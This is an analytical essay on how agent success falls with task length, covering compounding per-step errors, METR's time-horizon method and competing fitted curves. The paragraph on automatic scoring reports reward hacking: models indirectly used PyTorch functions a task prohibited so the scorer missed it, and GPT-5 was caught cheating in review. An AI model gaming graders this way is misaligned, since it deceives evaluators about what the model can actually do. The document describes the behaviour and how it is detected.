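| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the nine models succeeded every time at two steps, and none succeeded more than 33% of the time at sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps. If it failed at a steady rate per step, it would succeed 76% of the time at sixteen, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% at four steps to 20% at eight. All the success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

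It's less clear what caused them. Across the study, 21% of runs included output that the scaffold couldn't parse as an action, and this was more common in longer tasks. A sixteen-step chain could also be harder from its first step, as Zhao found for longer versions of other tasks. The table compares separate tasks, so it can't show whether the risk rose within a run.

When Mittal shortened the history that the agent could see, success fell faster with task length. Sinha and colleagues had found the opposite when they showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns. This is probably because the latest total in their task contains everything the model needs to continue, so hiding older turns removes old errors without removing anything useful. Mittal's agents probably lost some intermediate results that they still needed.

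### Do errors cluster in the same runs?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) make a different claim about per-step errors in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped the tasks by how long they estimated a person would need. Each model tried every task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in total. With the standard scaffold, the average success rate was 76% on tasks of up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

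Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than pⁿ because errors are correlated, since an agent that makes a wrong assumption tends to stick with it. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of the shortest tasks. Treating tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long, they predicted a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but observed 22%. For Mistral Nemo, they predicted 29% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and observed 12%.

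The same calculation for other models gives a different picture. This table uses their fourth power for the tasks of 30 minutes to two hours:

| Model | Success up to 5 minutes | Predicted, 30 minutes to 2 hours | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
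| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, including Mistral Nemo. If length means human time, the fourth power is also too low, since a 30-minute task is at least six times as long as a five-minute one. With a sixth power, all ten models did better than predicted. But the number of steps may not grow in proportion to human time. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task of 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of that length takes 15 to 25. So their data don't show that success falls faster than pⁿ, and on the simplest reading it falls more slowly.

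Correlation between errors also tends to make success fall more slowly than pⁿ. For a given average error rate, it concentrates mistakes in fewer runs and leaves more runs with none, as in the earlier example of an agent that occasionally misreads its instructions. If success did fall faster than pⁿ, harder steps in the longer tasks would be a more natural explanation than correlation.

Khanal and colleagues present early failures as further evidence of correlation. GLM-4.5 Air completed no subtasks in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the figure rose from 2% to 11%. But errors have had little time to build up when an agent can't finish the first subtask, so the longest tasks seem to have been harder from the start. The scaffold also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which probably cut off more of the long tasks.

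The drop in performance on longer tasks depended heavily on the type of work. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, fell from 90% to 44% in software engineering but only from 74% to 71% in document processing. Giving agents a notebook for their observations, which uses up steps and context, didn't improve any model's scores on the longer tasks and lowered them for six of the ten.

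Clustering also happens when researchers average over different models, which explains why the figures in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* seem inconsistent. Mittal gives a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and uses it to project success rates of 42% at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. A 42% success rate at eight steps would require a per-step reliability of about 0.90, and 24% at a hundred would require about 0.986.

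The 0.61 is an average over models and tasks, so it doesn't describe any particular agent. Suppose one agent never fails and another gets each step right 22% of the time. Their average reliability is 0.61, but their average success rate at eight steps is 50%, because the first agent always succeeds and the second almost never does. Mittal's projections probably average success rates over many pairs of model and task whose reliability differs in this way. Raising 0.61 to the number of steps in a task is therefore not a reliable way to estimate an agent's chance of success.

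Runs of the same model can differ too. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute an MD5 hash through 196 tool calls, carrying four large numbers from each call to the next. At 99% reliability per call, 14% of runs would succeed. In 105 sessions with one provider, the model produced 21 correct hashes, 13 wrong ones and 71 with no result. It therefore succeeded in 62% of completed runs and 20% of all sessions, though the sessions with no result include some development runs that the researchers aborted.

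About a third of all sessions, and nearly half of those with no result, ended within the first 24 calls. If the failure rate per call had been constant and 20% of sessions had succeeded, only about 18% would have ended by then. Later in the procedure, seven runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64 rounds, and all seven failed. With the same model and input, success collapsed when the software didn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn.

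Serval saw a similar split with Qwen3-32B. Out of 20 runs, five made an error within 25 steps, and six made none in 400. If the chance of a first error were the same at every step, and low enough for six runs to finish without one, we would expect only one or two runs to fail in the first 25 steps. With so few runs this is only suggestive, but it fits a model that either makes an error early or settles into doing the task correctly.

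### Leaving the expected path

In open-ended tasks it is harder to say which steps are errors. Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MedCTA*, wrote 107 clinical questions about scans, tissue slides and reports. Each comes with a reference sequence, usually of two to four tool calls, that clinicians checked. The main comparison covers 18 models and 1,926 runs. For some models, the researchers also report the share of runs that still matched the reference sequence after each step:

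| Model | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.6% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 17.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.3% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This looks like a survival table with a very high failure rate at each step. For GPT-4o, 67% of runs left the path at the first step, 46% of the rest at the second, and about 89% of the remainder at the third. But these percentages rest on few runs, since only 35 survived the first step, 19 the second and 2 the third. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because the researchers used it to help draft the benchmark, so they leave it out of the main ranking.

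A model can leave the path and still reach the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 never matched the first step, yet its score of 31.3 out of 100 for final answers was the second best of the 18 models. Qwen3.5-9B matched the first step most often and scored 21.6. Across all models, one of the 36 runs that matched at least two steps ended in a correct answer (2.8%), compared with 10.7% of runs overall. Ashraf and colleagues caution that the runs with long matches come from the hardest tasks, so the lower rate doesn't mean that following the path does harm.

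Agents left the path mostly because they used fewer tools than the reference sequence (in 99% of runs) or sent commands in the wrong format. Skipping the tools can be sensible, since GPT-5.4 scored 60.7 when it answered the questions directly and 31.5 as an agent with tools. But the tools help when used well. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 31.3 to 66.4 when the researchers chose the right tool for it at each step. MedCTA therefore shows that these models are bad at running the tool loop, but its table can't be used to get p for the formula, because the formula would then predict no correct answers for Claude Opus 4.6.

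### When pⁿ is too optimistic and when it is too pessimistic

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends measuring an agent on separate stages of a task, predicting its success on the whole task from them, and then studying the difference between predicted and actual success. The experiments above suggest that whether actual success is above or below the prediction depends largely on how p is obtained.

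| Source of p | What the formula misses | pⁿ is usually |
|---|---|---|
| First or isolated steps, as in the running total | Later steps are harder | Too optimistic |
| Short versions of a task, as in Mittal's hidden chain | Success drops suddenly at some length | Too optimistic |
| All steps, including those after an error | Errors pile up in runs that have already failed | Too pessimistic |
| An average over several models or tasks | The strongest combinations keep succeeding | Too pessimistic |
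| Agreement with a reference path, as in MedCTA | Other routes can work | Too pessimistic |

*Beyond pass@1* is one of the pessimistic cases if we use human time as the exponent, but without a count of the steps, it can't show whether models fail at a steady rate per step.

Two departures from a steady failure rate appear in several of these studies. Steps often get harder as there is more to remember, which lowers success on long tasks. Failures also cluster in certain runs, models or parts of a task, so more long runs succeed than the average error rate would predict. Because these effects have opposite influences on long-task success, a pⁿ curve can fit the overall results quite well even when no agent fails at a steady rate.

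For an agent that must not make a single mistake, the best p is one measured on late steps in runs that have been correct so far, with the same model and scaffold. The closest measurements are Serval's step-by-step hazards and the test with a corrected history by Sinha and colleagues. Both used artificial tasks, and neither included a frontier model from 2026.

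## How is a horizon measured in human working time?

METR times people on a collection of tasks instead of counting steps, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each agent's success rate to the human times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of the original paper, describes how this worked for the first suite of 170 tasks, TH1. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, TH1.1, and kept the method almost unchanged.

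### The tasks

Most of the tasks come from HCAST, METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people from a minute to 30 hours, and range from easy ones like looking up a fact on Wikipedia to hard ones like fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Each task comes with written instructions, any files needed to start, and a program that scores the result. METR wanted realistic tasks instead of the hardest possible ones, so a professional with a few years of experience should be able to do most of them.

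RE-Bench adds a few machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. In one, the part of a language model that represents words as numbers has been scrambled, and the person or agent has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible.

These two collections were too hard for early models. GPT-3 failed every task in both. METR therefore wrote 66 single-step tasks, called SWAA (software atomic actions), that take people between one and 30 seconds. One task is to pick the file most likely to contain a password from four choices, including "credentials.txt". METR finished an initial set of 71 tasks before running any model on them, so that model results couldn't influence the choice of questions. It then dropped the five that more than one person had failed.

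| | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with human timings | 6 | 5 |

METR added 73 tasks to its new suite, dropped 15 and changed 53, according to *Time Horizon 1.1*. The dropped and changed tasks generally had confusing instructions, errors in the scoring program, or a loophole that let agents pass without doing the work. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them by accident or on purpose.

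Task lengths are unevenly distributed. TH1 had few tasks between about 15 seconds and four minutes, and TH1.1 has none over 30 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with TH1.1.

### Timing people

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For TH1, they made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than other people.

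Most of the people timed were outside contractors who had never seen the code. When METR gave contractors a few real issues from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

METR's usual timing method adds seconds to tens of seconds, which is too much for a two-second SWAA task. So METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app that stopped the clock when they chose an answer.

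METR calculates the human time for a task by taking the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If three people need 1, 2 and 32 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary mean is almost 12, because one very slow person affects the geometric mean less. The geometric mean suits the data because people's times on a task roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which taking twice the typical time is about as common as taking half of it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted agents' performance better than the ordinary mean did.

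Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for TH1, 286 succeeded. METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates human time. Many people seem to have failed for reasons that don't apply to an agent, such as boredom or a lack of expertise in the subject. The pay scheme also rewarded people for guessing quickly, or for giving up and moving on to a task with better prospects.

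But leaving out failures probably makes the times for hard tasks too short, because the people who finish them tend to be the fast ones. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. If the human times are too short, so are the agents' horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

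Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the people who did the tasks. The human time horizon was about an hour and a half, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, for the same reasons that they leave out failures. Still, it means that a model with a two-hour horizon is not necessarily better than a professional who has two hours, or worse than one who has eight.

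When METR has no valid successful time for a task, a researcher estimates one, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate may draw on how long staff took when checking that the task worked, or on human times for similar tasks. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks in TH1. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in TH1.1 rely on an expert's estimate, including 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR calculated in March 2026 that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the task's true length.

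For RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could on each task and let them use AI tools. METR therefore counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The measured time includes reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on these steps. A ten-minute task might therefore contain only three minutes of work on the problem itself, and the difference between five and ten minutes may be a poor measure of difficulty.

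### Running the agents

For most models in the 2025 paper, METR used a simple scaffold. The model wrote a Python or Bash command, the scaffold ran it and returned the output, and this repeated until the model submitted an answer or hit a usage limit. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle as an agent, so METR gave it a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. At each turn, o1 proposed six actions and rated each twice, and the scaffold carried out the one with the highest average rating.

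METR now chooses from several scaffolds, including developers' own products, such as Claude Code and Codex. It uses a small development set of tasks to choose the scaffold and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. These tasks don't count towards the horizon; otherwise, METR could end up tuning a scaffold to the tasks it uses for the measurement.

The software used to run a model can change its measured horizon. In January 2026 METR replaced Vivaria, its own system for running agents, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old TH1 tasks, o3's 50% horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 minutes in Inspect. Of the five models METR compared, only o3 and GPT-4o differed by more than chance would explain, and both did better in Vivaria.

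Once the scaffold is ready, METR runs the agent six times on each task in the main test set, compared with about eight times in the 2025 paper. Every run has a token limit and a time limit, and METR checks afterwards whether the agent had enough tokens. In the 2025 paper, most models' success rates levelled off at token counts far below the limit, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped them much. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have earned for the same task, at about $144 an hour.

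A program scores each run. Some tasks have a right answer, and others give a score between 0 and 1, which METR counts as a success if it reaches a threshold. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score that people had to reach when METR timed them. If METR had given partial credit instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon would have been nearly two hours rather than about one, because getting half of the points on average is easier than matching a human half of the time.

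Automatic scoring also leaves room for cheating, or "reward hacking", in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. For example, one RE-Bench task prohibits certain PyTorch functions, but some models used them indirectly in a way that the scoring program couldn't detect. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating.

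Measuring one model takes at least one or two weeks. All the runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to review the flagged runs.

### From success rates to a horizon

METR now has a human time t for each task and a success rate for each agent on that task. It assumes that the probability of success has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

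where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. If t equals h, then (t/h)^β is 1 and p is one half, whatever the slope. This is a log-logistic curve, because p is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the logarithm of t.

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^β. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope β of 1 has even odds at two hours, odds of 1 to 2 at four hours and 1 to 4 at eight hours, or success rates of 50%, 33% and 20%. With a slope of 2, its success rate would be 20% at four hours and 6% at eight.

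METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's results as likely as possible. If S is the agent's success rate on a task and w is the task's weight, this means maximising the sum over all tasks of

w × (S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p))

Outcomes that the curve rates as unlikely lower this sum the most. A failure on a task where the curve predicts 99% success contributes ln 0.01, or −4.6, while a failure where it predicts 50% contributes only −0.7. A few careless failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, though some other types of curve are less sensitive to them. METR fits a separate curve for each agent. Until March 2026, its code also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, and removing that penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

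The same curve gives the horizon for any other threshold p. Rearranging the formula gives

(t/h)^β = 1/p − 1

and therefore

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.5, the bracketed term is 1, so t = h. For p = 0.8, it is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

GPT-5 makes a good example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures from the model's release: a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The slope that connects them is

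β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.815

Going the other way, 137 × (1/4)^(1/0.815) is 137 × 0.182, or 25 minutes. With h and β known, the curve predicts GPT-5's success rate at any length:

| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

In the 2025 paper, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. This corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1, so GPT-5 was fairly typical.

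### Weights and intervals

METR groups similar tasks, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword, into families because an agent that succeeds at one will often succeed at the others. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks of TH1.1, each containing 1 to 20 tasks.

METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Each task in a family of 16 crosswords has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts four times as much as a task with no others in its family. This is a compromise between weighting every task equally, which would make the crosswords count 16 times as much as the single task, and weighting every family equally, which would make them count the same.

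Even with weights, the measured horizon depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the suite. To estimate how much this matters, METR uses a bootstrap, which builds new suites by resampling the real one. It draws task families at random until it has as many as before, and it can draw the same family more than once, so some appear twice and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, and then runs within each task. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, fitting the curve again each time. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

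These intervals are wide. For GPT-5, the TH1 interval was 68 to 281 minutes. When METR measured the same model with TH1.1, the 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, which shows that the choice of tasks matters about as much as the interval suggests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an even wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite, so it depends entirely on extending the curve beyond the tasks measured.

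The errors for different models are closely correlated because all the models attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy set of eight-hour tasks, for example, would raise every strong model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend across models more than the horizon of any one model. The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, so the published intervals don't include errors in those times.

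### Why METR uses 50% and not 99%

To measure a horizon at some threshold, METR needs many tasks near the length where the agent succeeds that often. At 50%, each run is informative because success and failure are both common. At higher thresholds, nearby reliabilities are hard to distinguish, since an agent with 99% reliability fails about once in 100 tasks and one with 98% reliability fails about twice.

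The tasks would also have to be very short. GPT-5's curve puts its 99% horizon at

137 × (1/99)^(1/0.815) ≈ 0.49 minutes

or about 29 seconds. That falls in the gap between the SWAA tasks, most of which take a few seconds, and the HCAST tasks, most of which take more than four minutes. So the 29 seconds is a property of the curve that METR chose and not really a measurement. METR adds that very short tasks are harder to design and harder to time reliably.

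Errors in the tasks would also matter much more at a 99% threshold. If 2% of tasks have a faulty scoring program that rejects every answer, even a perfect agent succeeds only 98% of the time and has no 99% horizon. The same faults would only lower a 50% success rate to 49%. Such errors are plausible, since METR corrected or removed dozens of tasks when it made TH1.1.

METR also reports 80% horizons, which grew at nearly the same rate as 50% horizons in the 2025 paper. It expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend. That may well be right, but a similar trend would not show how long a task an agent can do almost without fail, which many users want to know.

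### What a 50% success rate means in practice

Of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half of the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 33% plus 17%, or 50%, even though it didn't have a 50% chance of completing each task.

The difference matters to a user who can check the results and try again. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each run, six runs would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, six runs would do so on about 66% of tasks. More runs would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining tasks would be ones the model never gets right.

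"Always" is slightly loose here because it refers to a small number of runs. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of passing eight runs in a row. With more runs, agents might therefore fail some tasks in the successful third and complete some in the failed third.

Length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard for an agent. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed at the same tasks, even after accounting for length, though less strongly. Two of the hardest tasks for their length ask the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function when each test of the function uses substantial resources. People can presumably do this in the measured time, but agents often did badly when they had no easy way to check whether they were right.

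Because repeated runs on a task often give the same result, they contain less information than the same number of independent runs. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the usual way of fitting the curve treats all runs as independent, an assumption they call "certainly wrong", though the fitted curve can still be accurate. Running GPT-5 another hundred times on the same tasks would give a more precise success rate for each task but would barely narrow the interval around its horizon. To narrow that interval, METR needs more tasks, especially long ones that people have completed while being timed.

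## What does a 50% horizon say about longer tasks and higher reliability?

A 50% horizon is one point on the curve that relates a model's success rate to task length. Using it to estimate the success rate on tasks twice as long, or the task length at which the model succeeds 99% of the time, requires an assumption about the curve's shape.

Ord's half-life model, from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, makes the simplest assumption, that the hazard is constant per minute of human time.

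### The half-life model

The pⁿ formula for steps then carries over to time. If the hazard is λ per minute and we cut a task of t minutes into n equal pieces, the success rate is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches e^(−λt). The success rate is one half when t = ln 2 / λ, which is the 50% horizon h, so we can also write the curve as

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its hazard would be 0.693/59, or about 1.2% per human minute.

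In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks should complete 81% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks. An agent should complete 25% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and about 6% of tasks four times as long.

Dividing up the work also doesn't change the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as it is to complete all of six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks. Only an exponential curve has this property. An agent halfway through a two-hour task with no mistakes so far therefore has the same chance of completing the second hour as a fresh agent has of completing a one-hour task.

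For any other threshold q, the horizon is h × ln q / ln 0.5:

| Threshold | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15, about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145, about 1/70 | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.00144, about 1/700 | 5 seconds |

Each further nine divides the horizon by ten.

METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes, while Ord's exponential curve predicts 19. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the estimates are. He also drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and found that they fitted about as well as METR's log-logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He thought the exponential was the better starting point because it has one adjustable parameter and the log-logistic has two. He didn't run a formal comparison and said that somebody should.

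Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. If the hazard is constant within a task, halving it doubles the horizon at every threshold. This would also explain why METR found nearly identical doubling times for the two horizons, 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%.

The later measurements don't fit as well. This table compares the model's prediction with METR's 80% horizon for three agents. The GPT-5 figures are those tdo quoted, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from METR's (2026) post on modelling assumptions.

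| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant hazard | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3 hours 51 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |

All three misses are in the same direction, which makes noise a less likely explanation. The 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 were also generally shorter than the half-life model predicts. The comparison is a bit indirect, because those horizons come from METR's fitted curve. Still, agents seem to fail more often on tasks well below their horizon than the half-life model predicts.

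Ord had already noticed a bigger discrepancy for people. They succeeded about half of the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours, where a constant hazard would predict about 0.4%. Perhaps people are better at repairing their mistakes. But Ord pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability, and such a mixture falls more slowly than an exponential even if each person has a constant hazard. The weaker people fail early, so most of the successes on long tasks come from the stronger ones.

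### A hazard that falls with length

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number to the half-life model, the shape κ:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for an ageing machine, and if κ is below 1, it falls. For example, if κ is 0.7, the hazard ten hours into a task is half of what it was after one hour. Doubling the task's length then raises the success rate to the power 2^0.7, or about 1.6, instead of squaring it as in the half-life model.

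Zhao reports that Hamilton found shape parameters of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. This changed Ord's mind, and he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a half-life after all. He was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

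This evidence is slightly weaker than it sounds, because all the models attempted the same tasks. If METR's short tasks include some unusually hard ones, every model will have a low shape. A low shape also doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, since tasks of unequal difficulty can produce the same curve. But the reason for the shape doesn't matter much for predicting success rates at other lengths. Agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

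Ord read the models' shape parameters as clustering around 0.6 and changing little as models improved over the years. Almost all the improvement was in the curve's other parameter, which sets the overall level of the hazard. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower shape parameter, closer to that of humans, because a lower value would produce what the model showed, a very good 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. Its fitted value was much the same as the other models', which puzzled Ord, and he suspected that there was too little data on any one model.

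To see what the difference in shape would mean, take a person and an agent who both have a 50% horizon of ten hours:

| Length of task | Agent (shape 0.6) | Person (shape 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 6% | 20% |

The person is worse at short tasks and much better at long ones. So a lower shape isn't better or worse in itself, and two workers with the same 50% horizon can be suited to quite different tasks.

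I wouldn't put much weight on the shape of the human curve, though. At a 99% success rate, this person's curve gives a horizon of about 0.4 seconds, which can't be right for a competent professional. Many of METR's human failures came from boredom and pay incentives, which can affect a task of any length. These failures would flatten the human curve even if people rarely made mistakes on short tasks they were trying to finish.

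METR's log-logistic curve also has a falling hazard when its slope is 1 or less. Ord reports that it fitted Hamilton's data slightly better than the Weibull did, but he still slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before seeing the data. The choice matters at high thresholds, because the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's in the fits Ord describes. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

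A factor of 20 isn't typical of the difference between the two families of curves, however. If a log-logistic curve matches a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 at both 50% and 80%, their 99% horizons differ only by a factor of about two. For the 99% horizons to differ by a factor of 20 when the 50% horizons are equal, the log-logistic's 80% horizon would have to be about twice as long as the Weibull's. So part of the uncertainty is about how steep the curve is in the range where METR has data, and better data there would reduce it.

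### Three curves through the same point

Suppose METR reports that an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours. Here are three curves consistent with that horizon. The shape of 0.7 and the slope of 0.8 are both within the range researchers have found for real agents.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 hour | 93% | 87% | 86% |
| Success at 5 hours | 71% | 65% | 64% |
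| Success at 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 20 hours | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| Success at 40 hours | 6% | 16% | 25% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 hours | 41 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 99.9% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |

For tasks of five to twenty hours, the three curves differ by at most 11 percentage points. But few people would leave an agent unsupervised on tasks it fails half the time, and at the reliability they would want, the task lengths given by the curves differ by large factors.

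Suppose a company knows the agent's 50% horizon exactly and will let the agent work unchecked only on tasks where it fails at most once in 100. If the company assumes a constant hazard, it will hand over tasks of up to 8.7 minutes. If the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is the true one, the agent will fail at about one in 30 tasks of that length, more than three times the failure rate the company planned for.

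The curves also give different predictions for long tasks, where some users can accept a low success rate because they can easily recognise a good result. Out of 40 such tasks that each take a person 40 hours, the agent would complete two or three under the half-life model's constant hazard, six on the Weibull curve and ten on the log-logistic curve. So of the three, the half-life model predicts the longest horizons at high reliability but the lowest success rates on long tasks.

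METR has far too few tasks to test which curve is right. At five hours, an evaluator would need about 170 independent tasks for the gap between the constant hazard and log-logistic curves to be two standard errors wide, and about 3,000 for the gap between the Weibull and log-logistic curves. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total, with lengths from one second upwards. At 40 hours, about 80 tasks would be enough to separate the Weibull from the log-logistic, but TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours.

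A real agent's results can be much less regular than any of these curves. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours, give or take 15 points, and at none between two and four hours. Its log-logistic curve gives about 40% at an hour and a half and 24% at three hours, and a constant hazard would give 35% and 12%. The 59-minute horizon is a compromise between these better-than-expected and worse-than-expected results. There were few tasks of these lengths, so the pattern could well be due to chance. But a user who looked only at the horizon in March 2025 would have been too pessimistic about 90-minute tasks and too optimistic about three-hour ones.

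### How long until the reliable horizon catches up?

If horizons keep growing, the gap between two thresholds can also be stated as a delay. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is always 1/69 of the 50% horizon. After the 50% horizon reaches a day, it must therefore double about 6.1 times (log₂ 69) before the 99% horizon also reaches a day. In general, if the horizon at a stricter threshold stays at a fraction r of the 50% horizon, it trails by log₂(1/r) doublings.

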